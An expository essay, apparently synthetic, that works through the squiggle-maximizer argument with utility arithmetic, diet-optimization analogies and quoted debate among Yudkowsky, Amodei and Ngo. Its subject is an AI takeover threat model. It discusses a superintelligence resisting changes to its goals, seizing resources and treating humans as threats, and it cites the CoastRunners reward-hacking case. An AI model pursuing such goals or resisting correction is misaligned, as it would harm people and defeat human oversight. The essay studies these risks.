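# Why a superintelligence with many goals might still fill the universe with a few repeated patterns

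## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

The paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use this thought experiment to consider what a very capable machine would do with a goal unrelated to human welfare. In the usual version, the machine is a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. It turns the Earth into paperclips, and then much of the reachable universe.

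Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people would be no better off if a superintelligence had many goals instead of only one. The argument is roughly that a strong optimizer would find the way to satisfy each goal that uses the fewest resources and repeat it on an enormous scale, filling the universe with a few kinds of object instead of one. Many people object to the story of a machine with only one goal. Humans care about many things at once, and it seems fair to expect the same of any mind complicated enough to take over a planet. They therefore expect a machine with a hundred goals to leave a varied universe, with some things in it perhaps worth having.

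### From paperclips to squiggles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version of the story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). To show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, he described a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture paperclips and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It resists because it judges every option by its current goals, and adopting a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom doubted that this reasoning applies to people, whose competing drives and ideals often add up to no identifiable top goal. He also proposed building friendliness into a superintelligence as its single explicit top goal, because the machine would then keep it.

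Yudkowsky's own definition, in *Paperclip maximizer*, is more exact. The agent's score is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Ten paperclips that last a year count the same as one that lasts ten years. The agent only has to prefer, between any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects to produce more paperclips. It doesn't have to be perfect or all-knowing.

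The later name, squiggle maximizer, arose because readers took the story to be about a factory owner who orders an AI to make paperclips and gets far too many. As the LessWrong wiki's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains, this reading makes it a story about people who specify the wrong goal, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the machine one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to any human. The paperclips in his version are molecule-sized shapes that nobody asked for but that happen to score well. "Squiggle" drops the association with stationery and keeps the idea of a small pattern that means nothing to humans.

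Some versions of the story start from a kinder-sounding goal. The wiki entry describes an AI that tries to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and ends up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". The phrase comes from a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky.

### The complaint about single-mindedness

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the complaint prominently in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that arguments that AI will inevitably seize power rest on a hidden assumption. They assume that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way, by choosing whatever action leads to the best result. Amodei reported that Anthropic's researchers find models messier than this. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or characters, from the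 human writing they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these characters rather than installing a new goal. Amodei still considers the danger real. He thinks that some fraction of the strange behaviours models develop will be coherent, persistent and destructive, and that this is worrying enough without any theory about single goals.

MIRI answered with a statement by Yudkowsky, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the essay. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples gives exactly the same results as one that wants only paperclips, and so does one that wants a hundred things: "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything." Writers use one goal because it is easier to explain. They can describe an action by the number of paperclips it is expected to produce, while the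 realistic version would need a long formula with terms for staples, giant mechanical clocks and a hundred other things.

Yudkowsky added a comparison with a creature that cares only about arranging dust specks into heaps whose size is a prime number. To that creature, humans look monomaniacal, because they keep pursuing music, friendship, food and justice, and no argument will persuade them to make prime heaps. The variety of human goals doesn't help the creature, because prime heaps are not among them. Similarly, an AI's having many goals does nothing for people if none of those goals concerns people.

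The reply addresses the first half of Amodei's complaint, about a single narrow goal, but not the second, about clean consequentialist pursuit. Mowshowitz addresses the second half. He expects the psychological complexity of present models to fall away as they grow more capable, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* grants Yudkowsky's point about the number of goals but redefines a "monomaniacal" agent as one whose values never change with its circumstances. An agent that wants different things in different contexts would not be monomaniacal in this sense, however few or many things it wants at any given moment. Both disputes are about whether the agent steadily maximizes anything, and the argument about many goals assumes that it does.

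### Utility functions, weighted sums and tiling

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Saying that a machine "wants" paperclips means that its utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes with more paperclips, and that it chooses its actions accordingly. Since no agent can be certain what its actions will lead to, it compares them by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If each paperclip adds one unit of utility, a plan with an even chance of producing 100 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 50.

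Suppose the judges at a village garden show award 2 points for each tomato and 5 for each marrow, and the highest total wins. A plot with 60 tomatoes and 8 marrows scores 120 + 40 = 160, so it beats a plot with 20 tomatoes and 15 marrows, which scores 40 + 75 = 115. The judges' rule is a utility function. More specifically, it is a weighted sum, which multiplies each goal's score by a fixed weight, here 2 or 5, and adds the results. Tomatoes and marrows are plural goals, meaning several final goals held by one agent. An agent can have any number of goals and still maximize a single utility function. Much of the quarrel about monomania comes from confusing having one utility function with having one goal.

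Suppose a gardener cares only about winning the cup, and the rules count every tomato equally, whatever its size or taste. She finds the smallest variety the judges will accept and plants the whole plot with it. That variety is a pattern, which is a type of physical arrangement that someone can copy. Covering the plot with it is tiling, which means using most of the available space and material for copies of one pattern or a few. A real gardener would leave room for a path and a bench and grow something nice for supper, because she wants those things too. A utility function that describes her has to include them. The judges' rule doesn't include them, so a gardener who wanted only what the rule counts would have no reason to keep the bench.

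In general form the weighted sum looks like this:

U = w₁·f₁(x₁) + w₂·f₂(x₂) + … + wₙ·fₙ(xₙ)

Each x is the amount of some thing in the world, each f turns that amount into a score, and each w is a weight. In Yudkowsky's example, the weights are 2 for paperclips, 3 for staples and 1,000 for giant mechanical clocks. In the simplest case f is a count, so the millionth paperclip adds as much as the first. Yudkowsky also allows for terms that "all asymptote at different rates", which means that each score climbs towards a ceiling, some quickly and some slowly. If f(x) = x/(x + 100), then 100 paperclips score 0.5, 900 score 0.9 and 9,900 score 0.99. The first hundred add more to the total than all the later ones together. Economists call this diminishing returns.

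### The argument in steps

Put in these terms, the argument has five steps.

1. Resources are finite. However far the agent spreads, it can reach only so much matter and energy, and whatever goes into one thing is unavailable for another.
2. The agent maximizes a combined score. All its goals enter one utility function, in the standard version a weighted sum, and it carries out the plan with the highest expected total.
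3. Each goal has a cheapest way of being met. Of all the arrangements that count as a paperclip, one costs the least matter and energy per point. Staples have their own cheapest design, and so do clocks.
4. The agent repeats that design. If the first copy was the cheapest way to earn a point, then a copy is also the cheapest way to earn the next one, and a different design would cost more for the same gain.
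5. None of the repeated things is a flourishing person. People are elaborate and expensive to keep, and a goal that does not call for them specifically will have some cheaper solution.

If all five hold, a universe controlled by an agent with a hundred goals contains at most about a hundred patterns, repeated in vast numbers, and no one to observe them. The count could be lower, because one molecule might qualify as both a paperclip and a staple, and because in some cases the best division of resources is a corner solution, in which one goal gets everything. "Exactly the same results" is therefore loose as a description of the objects, since a hundred patterns are not one, but Yudkowsky means that the results are the same in the respect that matters to him.

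*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the fifth step most plainly. It is part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to the overwhelming majority of problems, so a future shaped by superintelligences will include such people only if the superintelligences care specifically about their existing and flourishing. Whether one of a superintelligence's many goals might happen to be about this is a separate question.

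The list also depends on an unstated premise, that the agent does not stop early. A machine that made a thousand paperclips and a thousand staples and then switched itself off would tile nothing. Yudkowsky argues that having many goals makes stopping early less likely. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he supposes that training gives an AI an uncontrolled utility function with a hundred pieces. He expects at least one piece to range over enough of the world that the agent can always do slightly better by spending a little more energy. Even if the other ninety-nine are modest, that one piece is enough to make it worth enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all the star's output. This argument concerns how much energy the agent uses. It does not settle what the agent builds with that energy, which could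 in principle be a million different things.

### Few kinds of things, and nothing worth having

The five steps lead to two conclusions that people tend to state together. The variety claim is that the outcome would contain few kinds of things. The value claim is that none of those things would be worth having. Steps 3 and 4 support the variety claim, and step 5 supports the value claim. Either claim could be true while the other is false.

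A universe can have little variety and still, at least by some people's standards, a great deal of value. Some hedonic utilitarians, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, have imagined filling space with "hedonium", matter in whatever arrangement produces the most happiness. This is tiling with a single pattern, and its supporters would call it the best possible outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that is harder to classify. They imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty, which steers the world into one "best" day and repeats it forever. They regard such a future as a catastrophe, though they do not think it likely. Unlike a molecular squiggle, the repeated day is good and has people in it, so anyone who condemns this future has to object to the repetition itself.

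Conversely, a universe could be endlessly varied and worth nothing. An agent might want to make crystals, with no two alike. It would fill the galaxies with shapes that never recur, but if nobody is there to see them and the agent feels nothing, it is hard to say for whom this is any better than paperclips.

Whether an outcome is "worth having" depends on the standard used, since by the paperclip maximizer's own standard paperclips are worth everything. Yudkowsky holds that squiggles have no value even from a very cosmopolitan point of view, one that would welcome minds and pleasures quite unlike human ones.

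Of the two claims, his case depends on the one about value. In an online discussion in 2024, he said that the squiggles being small and simple is a likely guess, that nothing further depends on it, and that nickel squiggles as large as a solar system would be no more valuable. When pressed for a number, he guessed that perhaps one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but said the figure might be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He also said he would not be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. In his statement about one goal or a hundred, the only idea he calls load-bearing is that none of the AI's goals is a galaxy full of sentient beings who have fun and care about each other.

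## How an optimizer divides resources among many goals

An agent with several goals and limited matter has to decide how much matter each goal gets. The division depends mainly on how the agent's score for each goal grows as it makes more copies of whatever satisfies that goal. An example with invented numbers shows the main cases.

The agent has 1,000,000 units of matter. It wants clips, staples and clocks, to which its utility function gives weights of 2, 3 and 5. A clip takes 1 unit of matter, a staple 2 and a clock 5. These figures are for the designs that use the least matter and still count. Such designs will usually be small, so a clock here may look nothing like a familiar one. Clocks have the largest weight, but the agent won't necessarily build mostly clocks, because each one also takes the most matter.

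### When every copy counts the same

With linear scores, the agent's total is:

U = 2 × clips + 3 × staples + 5 × clocks

The best choice depends on how much matter each item uses as well as on its weight, and a clock uses five times as much as a clip. Dividing each item's weight by the matter it uses gives the points earned per unit of matter, which are 2 for clips, 1.5 for staples and 1 for clocks. The agent therefore turns everything into clips and scores 2,000,000. Making only staples would score 1,500,000, making only clocks would score 1,000,000, and splitting the matter equally among the three would score 1,500,000.

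No mixture can do better than clips alone. If a plan includes a clock, the agent can melt it down, losing 5 points but recovering 5 units of matter, enough for 5 clips worth 10 points. Melting a staple loses 3 points and yields two clips worth 4. Any plan with a clock or staple can therefore be improved, so the best plan has only clips, which is called a corner solution. In the linear case, Yudkowsky's remark that many goals give exactly the same results as one is literally true of the objects built, because the agent with three goals builds what an agent with only the first would build.

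A small change in the matter needed per staple can change which product the agent makes. If each staple takes 1.51 units, staples yield 1.987 points per unit of matter and the agent makes a million clips. If each takes 1.49, they yield 2.013 and the agent makes about 671,000 staples and no clips. The matter needed per staple differs by little more than 1 per cent between the two cases, and the total score by less than 1 per cent, but every unit of matter goes to a different use. At exactly 1.50 the two products tie, and any mixture scores the same.

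### When each further copy counts for less

With diminishing returns, the agent's best plan divides matter so that one more unit would add the same amount to the score whichever goal received it. If a unit added more as clips than as clocks, the agent could raise its score by moving matter from clocks to clips.

Take logarithmic scores, where each doubling of the number of copies adds the same amount. When there are already x copies, one more adds about 1/x. A unit of matter buys 1/c copies of something that costs c, so it adds w/(c·x) points, where w is the weight. Since c·x is simply the matter m already spent on that goal, this equals w/m. The rule becomes

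2/m₁ = 3/m₂ = 5/m₃

and the matter divides in the ratio 2 : 3 : 5, or 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The agent makes 200,000 clips, 150,000 staples and 100,000 clocks. Costs have dropped out of the division altogether. If clocks became twice as expensive, they would still get half the matter, and the agent would have half as many of them. (The same arithmetic turns up in Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains.)

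With square-root scores, one more copy adds about 1/(2√x) to a goal's score, so one more unit of matter adds about w/(2√(c·m)) to the weighted total. Setting these gains equal across the goals makes each share proportional to w²/c, which is 4 for clips, 4.5 for staples and 5 for clocks. Dividing by their total of 13.5 gives shares of about 30, 33 and 37 per cent. The amount of matter each copy needs affects the split again, though far less than in the linear case.

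The square root is the power x^0.5. As the power gets closer to 1, the split moves back toward giving everything to one goal. With x^0.9, clips take almost nine-tenths of the matter. The last row of the table uses the form x/(x + 100) from earlier.

| How copies score | Clips | Staples | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly linear, x^0.9 | 89.5% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Square root, √x | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% |
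| Logarithm, ln x | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Levelling off, x/(x + 100) | 16% | 28% | 56% |

Diminishing returns greatly change the proportions, but the agent still makes only three kinds of object, the most efficient design for each goal, and still uses all the matter. The last row shows how small a gain is enough to keep the agent going. The score there can't exceed 10. The agent reaches 9.922 with 100,000 units of matter and 9.992 with the full million. It uses the last 900,000 units to gain 0.07 points because nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

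So far all three goals have had curves of the same shape. In Yudkowsky's version the terms level off at different rates, so the division of resources can change considerably with the amount available. Suppose clips have a square-root score and the other two goals have logarithmic ones, with the same weights and costs. An agent with 100 units of matter puts 46 per cent into clips, 20 into staples and 34 into clocks, which looks balanced. With a million units it puts 99.2 per cent into clips. The goal whose returns fall off most slowly takes a growing share as resources grow, and someone who had seen only the smaller allocation would have had trouble guessing which goal that was. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a friend's apparent lack of desire to rule the universe is weak evidence about what he would do with it, since he has never had the chance.

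### Satiable goals, and the one that isn't

Some goals can be fully satisfied. If scores are linear again, but clips and staples stop counting after 1,000 copies each, the agent makes 1,000 clips from 1,000 units of matter and 1,000 staples from 2,000 units, using 0.3 per cent of its stock. It turns the other 99.7 per cent into 199,400 clocks, which got nothing when all the goals were open-ended because they yield the fewest points per unit of matter. The agent would make just as many clocks if each were worth only a millionth of a point, because the remaining matter has no other use.

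George Dantzig, who invented the standard method for solving linear problems like these, met the same effect when he used a computer to plan his own diet. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025) recounts that in the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight, he asked the computer for the menu that would make him feel fullest on under 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes. He limited those to three a day and got two pounds of bran. When he limited the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced it.

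Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to superintelligence in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the online material for their book. A person's wish for oxygen is satiable. A diver in trouble will fight for air, but people on land don't keep stockpiling canisters. A wish to make the world better is much harder to satisfy, so a person with both wishes is insatiable overall. An AI with a hundred goals is likewise insatiable if one of them is open-ended, as in Yudkowsky's argument about the Dyson sphere.

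They also describe two ways in which a goal that looks modest can use up all available resources. An agent may never be certain that it has succeeded, so it can always use more resources to check. Or it may want something to last, so it can always use more to defend it, for instance against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use extra energy to make sure that the car was red and that nobody would ever paint it blue. Bostrom had made the point about certainty in *Superintelligence* (2014), with an AI that wants exactly a million paperclips and keeps recounting them in case it has hallucinated some.

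Suppose, in the example, that clips, staples and clocks each stop adding points after 1,000 copies. The full set uses 8,000 units of matter and scores 10,000 points. Suppose the agent estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has made a mistake that forfeits the whole score, so its expected score is 9,990. Suppose also that each 100,000 units of matter it turns into sensors and computers halves the remaining chance of error. The first round of checking adds 5 points to the expected score and the second adds 2.5. The ninth adds only 0.02, but the agent still carries it out because more clips, staples or clocks would add nothing. Sensors and computers now make up nine-tenths of its world, although they are not part of its utility function.

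This result assumes that checking is safe. If each round carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of wrecking the finished set, the expected loss would be 1 point per round, and the agent would stop after the third round, having used less than a third of its matter. The risk may well be larger than the gain for an AI that still shares the planet with people who could fight back. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI with nothing left to fear, and it is harder to see what the risk would be in that case.

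They add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is insatiable. If each goal had an independent 5 per cent chance of being insatiable, an agent with three goals would have a 14 per cent chance of having at least one such goal, and an agent with a hundred goals would have a 99.4 per cent chance. On this view, the complexity that critics find reassuring makes the problem worse. However, the calculation depends heavily on the chances being independent, and all of an agent's goals come out of the same training. If that training tends to produce goals about the task at hand, all hundred goals may be modest.

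### Goals that are narrow in scope

A goal has broad scope if it concerns a large part of space and time, such as making as many paperclips as possible anywhere and forever, and narrow scope if it concerns a limited place, period or amount. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointed out that even a true utility maximizer has little reason to control everything if its utility function is easily satiable or covers only the near future. For example, someone who cares most about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Grace thinks commercial demand for AIs with very long horizons may be limited, since people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years. She also thinks it is unclear whether training on short tasks would accidentally produce long-term goals.

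The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives a similar example in *Instrumental Divergence*. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. After the delivery, though, it might still devote the planet to confirming that the milk arrived. A deadline is a better safeguard than haste, because if the goal is for the milk to arrive within the next ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can affect whether the goal is met.

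Gallow's wider analysis gives the worry about certainty some support. He finds that even if an agent's desires were picked at random, rationality would bias it towards choices that leave less to chance. But this bias only describes the odds across many possible agents, and it falls well short of showing that almost any agent would use a galaxy's resources to become more certain that it had met its goals.

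Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to expect narrow goals. One is that they are more complicated. He thinks a utility function that covers everything the agent knows about is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort, so an uncontrolled training process is more likely to produce the simpler one. He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn. A version that gave away a pawn or two once it was sure of winning would be harder to build. Another reason is that companies would not settle for an AI with narrow goals. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

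He also doubts that a lazy agent would stay lazy. Such an agent, called a satisficer, accepts any plan that scores above some threshold, without looking for the best. Building a maximizer to do the work is one such plan, and it may even take the least effort. This shows that a satisficer could build a maximizer, not that it would, since many other plans also clear the threshold. The point about simplicity matters more, and it is a claim about what training produces, so studying utility functions can't settle it.

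Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would probably fare badly even if every one of an AI's goals were satiable. The AI may still need a solar system or a galaxy to satisfy them. It may see humans as rivals for that territory, or as a threat because they could build a second superintelligence. It also starts on Earth. In the example, three goals capped at 1,000 copies need only 8,000 of the million units of matter, but if people live on the nearest 8,000 units, an indifferent agent has no reason to fetch its material from further away. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the situation of chimpanzees, which are endangered mainly because humans want land and timber, and hardly at all because anyone wishes them harm.

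If the agent's goals could be fully satisfied, we could no longer predict that it would use up everything or fill the whole universe with repeated patterns. Whether people survived would then depend on where the agent got its materials and whom it considered a threat.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses the same logic for a hopeful purpose, proposing that developers give an AI whatever it wants that they can easily provide. It focuses on an AI that mostly wants to help and cannot yet overpower its developers, but does sloppy safety work because it also wants to score well. Satisfying that desire might free the AI to do the work properly. In the example, this means supplying enough clips that the AI's remaining effort goes to clocks, which helps only if the developers want clocks. The proposal's first line of defence is still to avoid unwanted motives.

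### How many patterns the best plan needs

Apart from sensors and defences, the agent in the example never built more than three kinds of object. A similar limit applies far more generally. An agent might have billions of possible patterns to choose from, where each copy of a pattern uses some matter and adds some amount, possibly zero, to the agent's total for each goal. If there are N goals and matter is the only scarce resource, then some optimal plan uses at most N patterns.

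To prove this, suppose the best plan uses more than N patterns. Each pattern has a list of N numbers that give its contribution to each tally. With more than N such lists, the agent can always make more of some patterns and fewer of others, in fixed proportions, without changing any tally. It can make this swap in either direction, and at least one direction uses no extra matter. The agent keeps swapping in that direction until one of the patterns disappears, which leaves the score unchanged because the tallies are unchanged. It repeats the process until only N patterns remain.

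Suppose an agent has two goals, one measured by a clip tally and the other by a staple tally. A clip adds 1 to the first tally and uses 1 unit of matter, a staple adds 1 to the second and uses 2, and a hybrid adds 1 to both and uses 2.5. A plan with 150 clips, 100 staples and 100 hybrids has tallies of 250 and 200 and uses 600 units. Replacing one clip and one staple with one hybrid leaves both tallies unchanged and saves half a unit. After a hundred replacements, there are 50 clips, no staples and 200 hybrids, which use 550 units. The plan now has two patterns instead of three, and the agent can use the 50 units it saved to make more of them. If a hybrid used exactly 3 units, the replacement would save nothing and the two plans would tie, so the result guarantees only that *some* optimal plan has no more patterns than goals.

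The bound stays the same if the utility function takes the square root or logarithm of each tally, or caps it, after the copies are added up. If the utility function is linear, its fixed weights merge all the tallies into a single number, so N is in effect 1 and one pattern is enough, which is the corner solution again. The proof also treats copies as divisible, so a real plan might include a few copies of other things to use up leftover material.

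With N goals and m scarce resources, an optimizer needs at most N + m − 1 distinct patterns, so each additional scarce resource raises the limit by only one. Suppose an agent that wants only clips has 1,000 units each of matter and energy. One design takes 1 unit of matter and 3 of energy, and another takes 3 of matter and 1 of energy. If the agent uses only one design, it runs out of one resource after 333 clips. If it makes 250 of each, it uses up both resources and gets 500 clips, so it does best with two patterns even though it has one goal.

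Diets illustrate the bound with real data. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest way to get adequate amounts of nine nutrients from a list of 77 foods. With nine requirements, the bound allows at most nine foods, and Stigler's diet used five: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent a total of about 120 days finding the true optimum, which was 24 cents a year cheaper. Stigler did not recommend his diet to anyone. According to Conversable Economist, he observed that professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much as his because dieticians also allow for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods.

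The few patterns that survive may also get very unequal shares of the matter. In the textbook example *Optimized Diet*, a restaurant adds carrots, cabbage and pickled cucumber to its meals to meet three nutritional rules at the lowest cost. The cheapest mix contains all three vegetables, but 290 of the roughly 340 grams are pickled cucumber, which the restaurant has in its cellar and can't otherwise sell.

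Real shoppers buy more kinds of products than the bound allows. In the economist Kelvin Lancaster's theory, people buy goods for characteristics such as energy or vitamins, so the bound implies that nobody buys more products than there are relevant characteristics. Berend Wierenga tested this in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (1984) on Dutch housewives, who had 15 guilders to spend on a week's vegetables for a family of four and 15 kinds to choose from. He measured four characteristics: distinction, energy, vitamins and minerals, and taste. For the 150 women in the main analysis, the model with linear scores predicted an average of 1.00 kinds of vegetable each, and allowing for satiation raised that to 1.96, but the women chose 8.49. When Wierenga added a separate term that rewarded variety for its own sake, the predictions rose to between 8.00 and 8.51.

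The close match is less impressive than it looks, because a model with a free weight on variety will naturally predict varied baskets better. The women may also have cared about characteristics he hadn't measured, or had children who liked different foods. But the term he added does show where the bound stops applying. Variety is a property of the whole basket, so the shopper can't calculate it by adding up a score for each item. The bound needs separable goals, whose scores are sums over separate pieces of the world, or at least goals that depend on such sums. If a goal instead rewards an even spread across patterns, an optimizer with only that goal may need to use every pattern in the catalogue.

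### If there are a million goals

With a hundred goals, the bound allows at most a hundred patterns, which sounds like a dull universe. With a million goals it allows a million patterns, and whether that counts as few depends on the comparison. A million is tiny compared with the number of objects that could be made. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so if every object took a million atoms, the planet would yield 10⁴⁴ objects, or 10³⁸ copies of each pattern. But a visitor might still find them varied. If all the patterns were equally common and thoroughly mixed, someone who examined a thousand objects at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing the same pattern twice.

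The patterns probably wouldn't be equally common. Suppose every pattern takes the same amount of resources to make and the weights fall off with rank, so that the second goal has half the weight of the first, the third a third, and so on down to the millionth. Under logarithmic scores, the optimizer divides matter in proportion to the weights, and the top thousand goals get about 52 per cent of it. Under square-root scores, it divides matter in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the top goal gets 61 per cent and the top ten get 94. Under linear scores, the top goal gets everything, and the other 999,999 make no difference. The bound is the same in all three cases, but the visitor would see very different mixes of patterns.

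Whether the bound applies also depends on how we count goals. Suppose an agent wants one each of a million different crystals. If each crystal counts as a separate satiable goal, the bound allows a million patterns, and the agent may use all of them. If the complete set counts as a single goal, that goal isn't a sum over separate crystals, so the bound doesn't apply. The crystals are the same either way, so having few goals implies few patterns only if copies can satisfy each goal.

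## Whether each goal would be met by copies of one cheap pattern

Copies can satisfy any goal that amounts to a count. An agent that scores one point per clock gains nothing by varying the design, but it gains a lot by making each clock smaller, because it can use the saved matter to make more clocks. It will keep shrinking the clock until anything smaller would no longer count as a clock under its utility function.

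Yudkowsky gave this explanation for tiny squiggles in a 2024 online discussion with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. He compared the agent to people who buy cookies for a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars. He wrote that even when people are only having fun, they avoid spending far more on it than they need to, because they would use up their resources and have less fun overall.

Ngo's questions also led Yudkowsky to guess that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would mostly make tiny squiggles, though he admitted that he had never considered the question before that day. He allowed that his odds could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which would put the probability anywhere between 0.3 and 97 per cent, so the guess is hardly evidence of how common tiny squiggles would be. This matters little to his case, which depends only on the objects being worthless.

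### How small the unit gets

The cookie comparison explains why an agent would avoid waste. But avoiding waste leads to tiny objects only if an object's score grows more slowly than its size. Suppose an agent has a million units of matter, and its score for each object depends on the object's size, s. The smallest object that counts has size 1. The table shows the agent's total score for three plans that each use all the matter.

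| Score per object | 1,000,000 objects of size 1 | 10,000 objects of size 100 | One object of size 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point, whatever the size | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| √s | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| s | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| s² | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

If an object scores s^p, the total is 1,000,000 × s^(p−1). This falls as objects get bigger when p is below 1, and rises when p is above 1. In the first two rows, the agent makes the smallest objects it can. In the third, which fits an agent that wants as much nickel as possible, size makes no difference. In the fourth, the agent puts all the nickel into one object. That would not be tiling with copies, but the universe would still have little variety.

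A fixed overhead for each clock can make an intermediate size best. If every clock needs a case that takes 10 units of matter, and a clock with a mechanism of size s scores √s, the best mechanism has size 10. Such a clock uses 20 units of matter and scores 0.158 points per unit, compared with 0.091 for a mechanism of size 1 or 100. The agent therefore makes 50,000 medium-sized clocks. The best pattern to repeat is the one that scores the most per unit of matter, which isn't necessarily the smallest.

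A much simpler system showed a similar tendency in 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of racing, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. One participant in the discussion with Ngo thought this was closer to Yudkowsky's reasoning than Ngo's own account was. In that reasoning, an agent looks for the best way to satisfy some part of its motivation, and if quantity matters to that part, the best way is presumably to make many copies of something microscopic.

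### Goals that add up piece by piece

Ngo agreed that an agent could have many goals, but he thought an argument was still needed for why any of them would be to fill the universe with squiggles. His explanation was that such goals are unusually simple. He offered this as the version of Yudkowsky's argument he wished he had known a few years earlier, but did not endorse it or claim that Yudkowsky would.

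Ngo has in mind goals that are "linearly decomposable", meaning that the agent can divide things into parts and score each part separately. He distinguishes four ways to do this. A goal decomposes over time if the agent can score each moment separately, as a game does when it awards points at every step. It decomposes over space if the agent can score each region without considering any other. The smaller the regions, the more decomposable the goal, which leads Ngo to the scale of molecules. A squiggle can fit in a volume a few nanometres across, which is too small for freedom or justice.

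A goal decomposes over possible worlds if the agent judges gambles by their expected utility. A risk-averse agent can pass this test, as a reader pointed out after Ngo gave risk aversion as one way to fail it. If an agent's utility is the square root of the number of clips, it values a certain 50 clips at 7.07 and an even chance of 100 or none at 5. It avoids the gamble, but it calculated the 5 by multiplying the utility in each possible world by its probability and adding the results. Finally, a goal decomposes over features if each feature adds a fixed amount whatever the others are, as clips and staples do in a weighted sum.

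Ngo argues that such goals are simple because the agent has to represent only the parts, not how they interact. Scoring each part of a 100-part object separately takes 100 numbers. Scoring the interaction between each pair of parts as well takes another 4,950.

Ngo needs a second property, broad scope, to get from decomposable goals to a universe full of squiggles. The goal "as many squiggles as possible in this room" relies on the idea of a room, which depends on human conventions and has many awkward edge cases. "In our lightcone", the region reachable without exceeding the speed of light, is a cleaner boundary because it is defined by physics. Ngo originally proposed goals with no bound, but changed this after the mathematician Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate the usual conditions for rational choice, which suggests that they are less simple than they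 look.

Ngo called these arguments vague and speculative, and they also rely on his claim that goals become simpler as an agent becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky is less committed to the view that goals will be simple, and described two ways an AI could end up with goals far more complicated than human ones. Training might create preferences much faster than evolution did, and the AI might keep many of them when it reflects on what it wants, though he thought the AI was much less likely to keep them than training was to create them. Alternatively, the AI's first attempts at reflection might contain a lot of detailed noise that becomes permanent. Complicated goals can still lead to a repeated pattern if the agent can add up separate scores for separate objects, but the pattern would take longer to describe.

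### Hedonium

Ngo compares these goals to those of utilitarians, who want to maximize total welfare but disagree about what it is. Some define it as an objective list of good things, such as friendship and knowledge, which preserves most of what people already value but takes longer to describe. Others count satisfied preferences, which is shorter to describe but gives seemingly meaningless preferences the same standing as ones most people would admire. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. The most extreme of them don't mind whether it occurs in a human mind, and would fill the universe with hedonium.

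Ngo argues that hedonic utilitarianism becomes a kind of squiggle maximizing, or filling the universe with copies of one small pattern, once science can identify the smallest circuit that produces pleasure. He suggests that an AI might come to maximize squiggles in the same way, by treating its many earlier values as rough approximations to one simple value and then pursuing that value everywhere.

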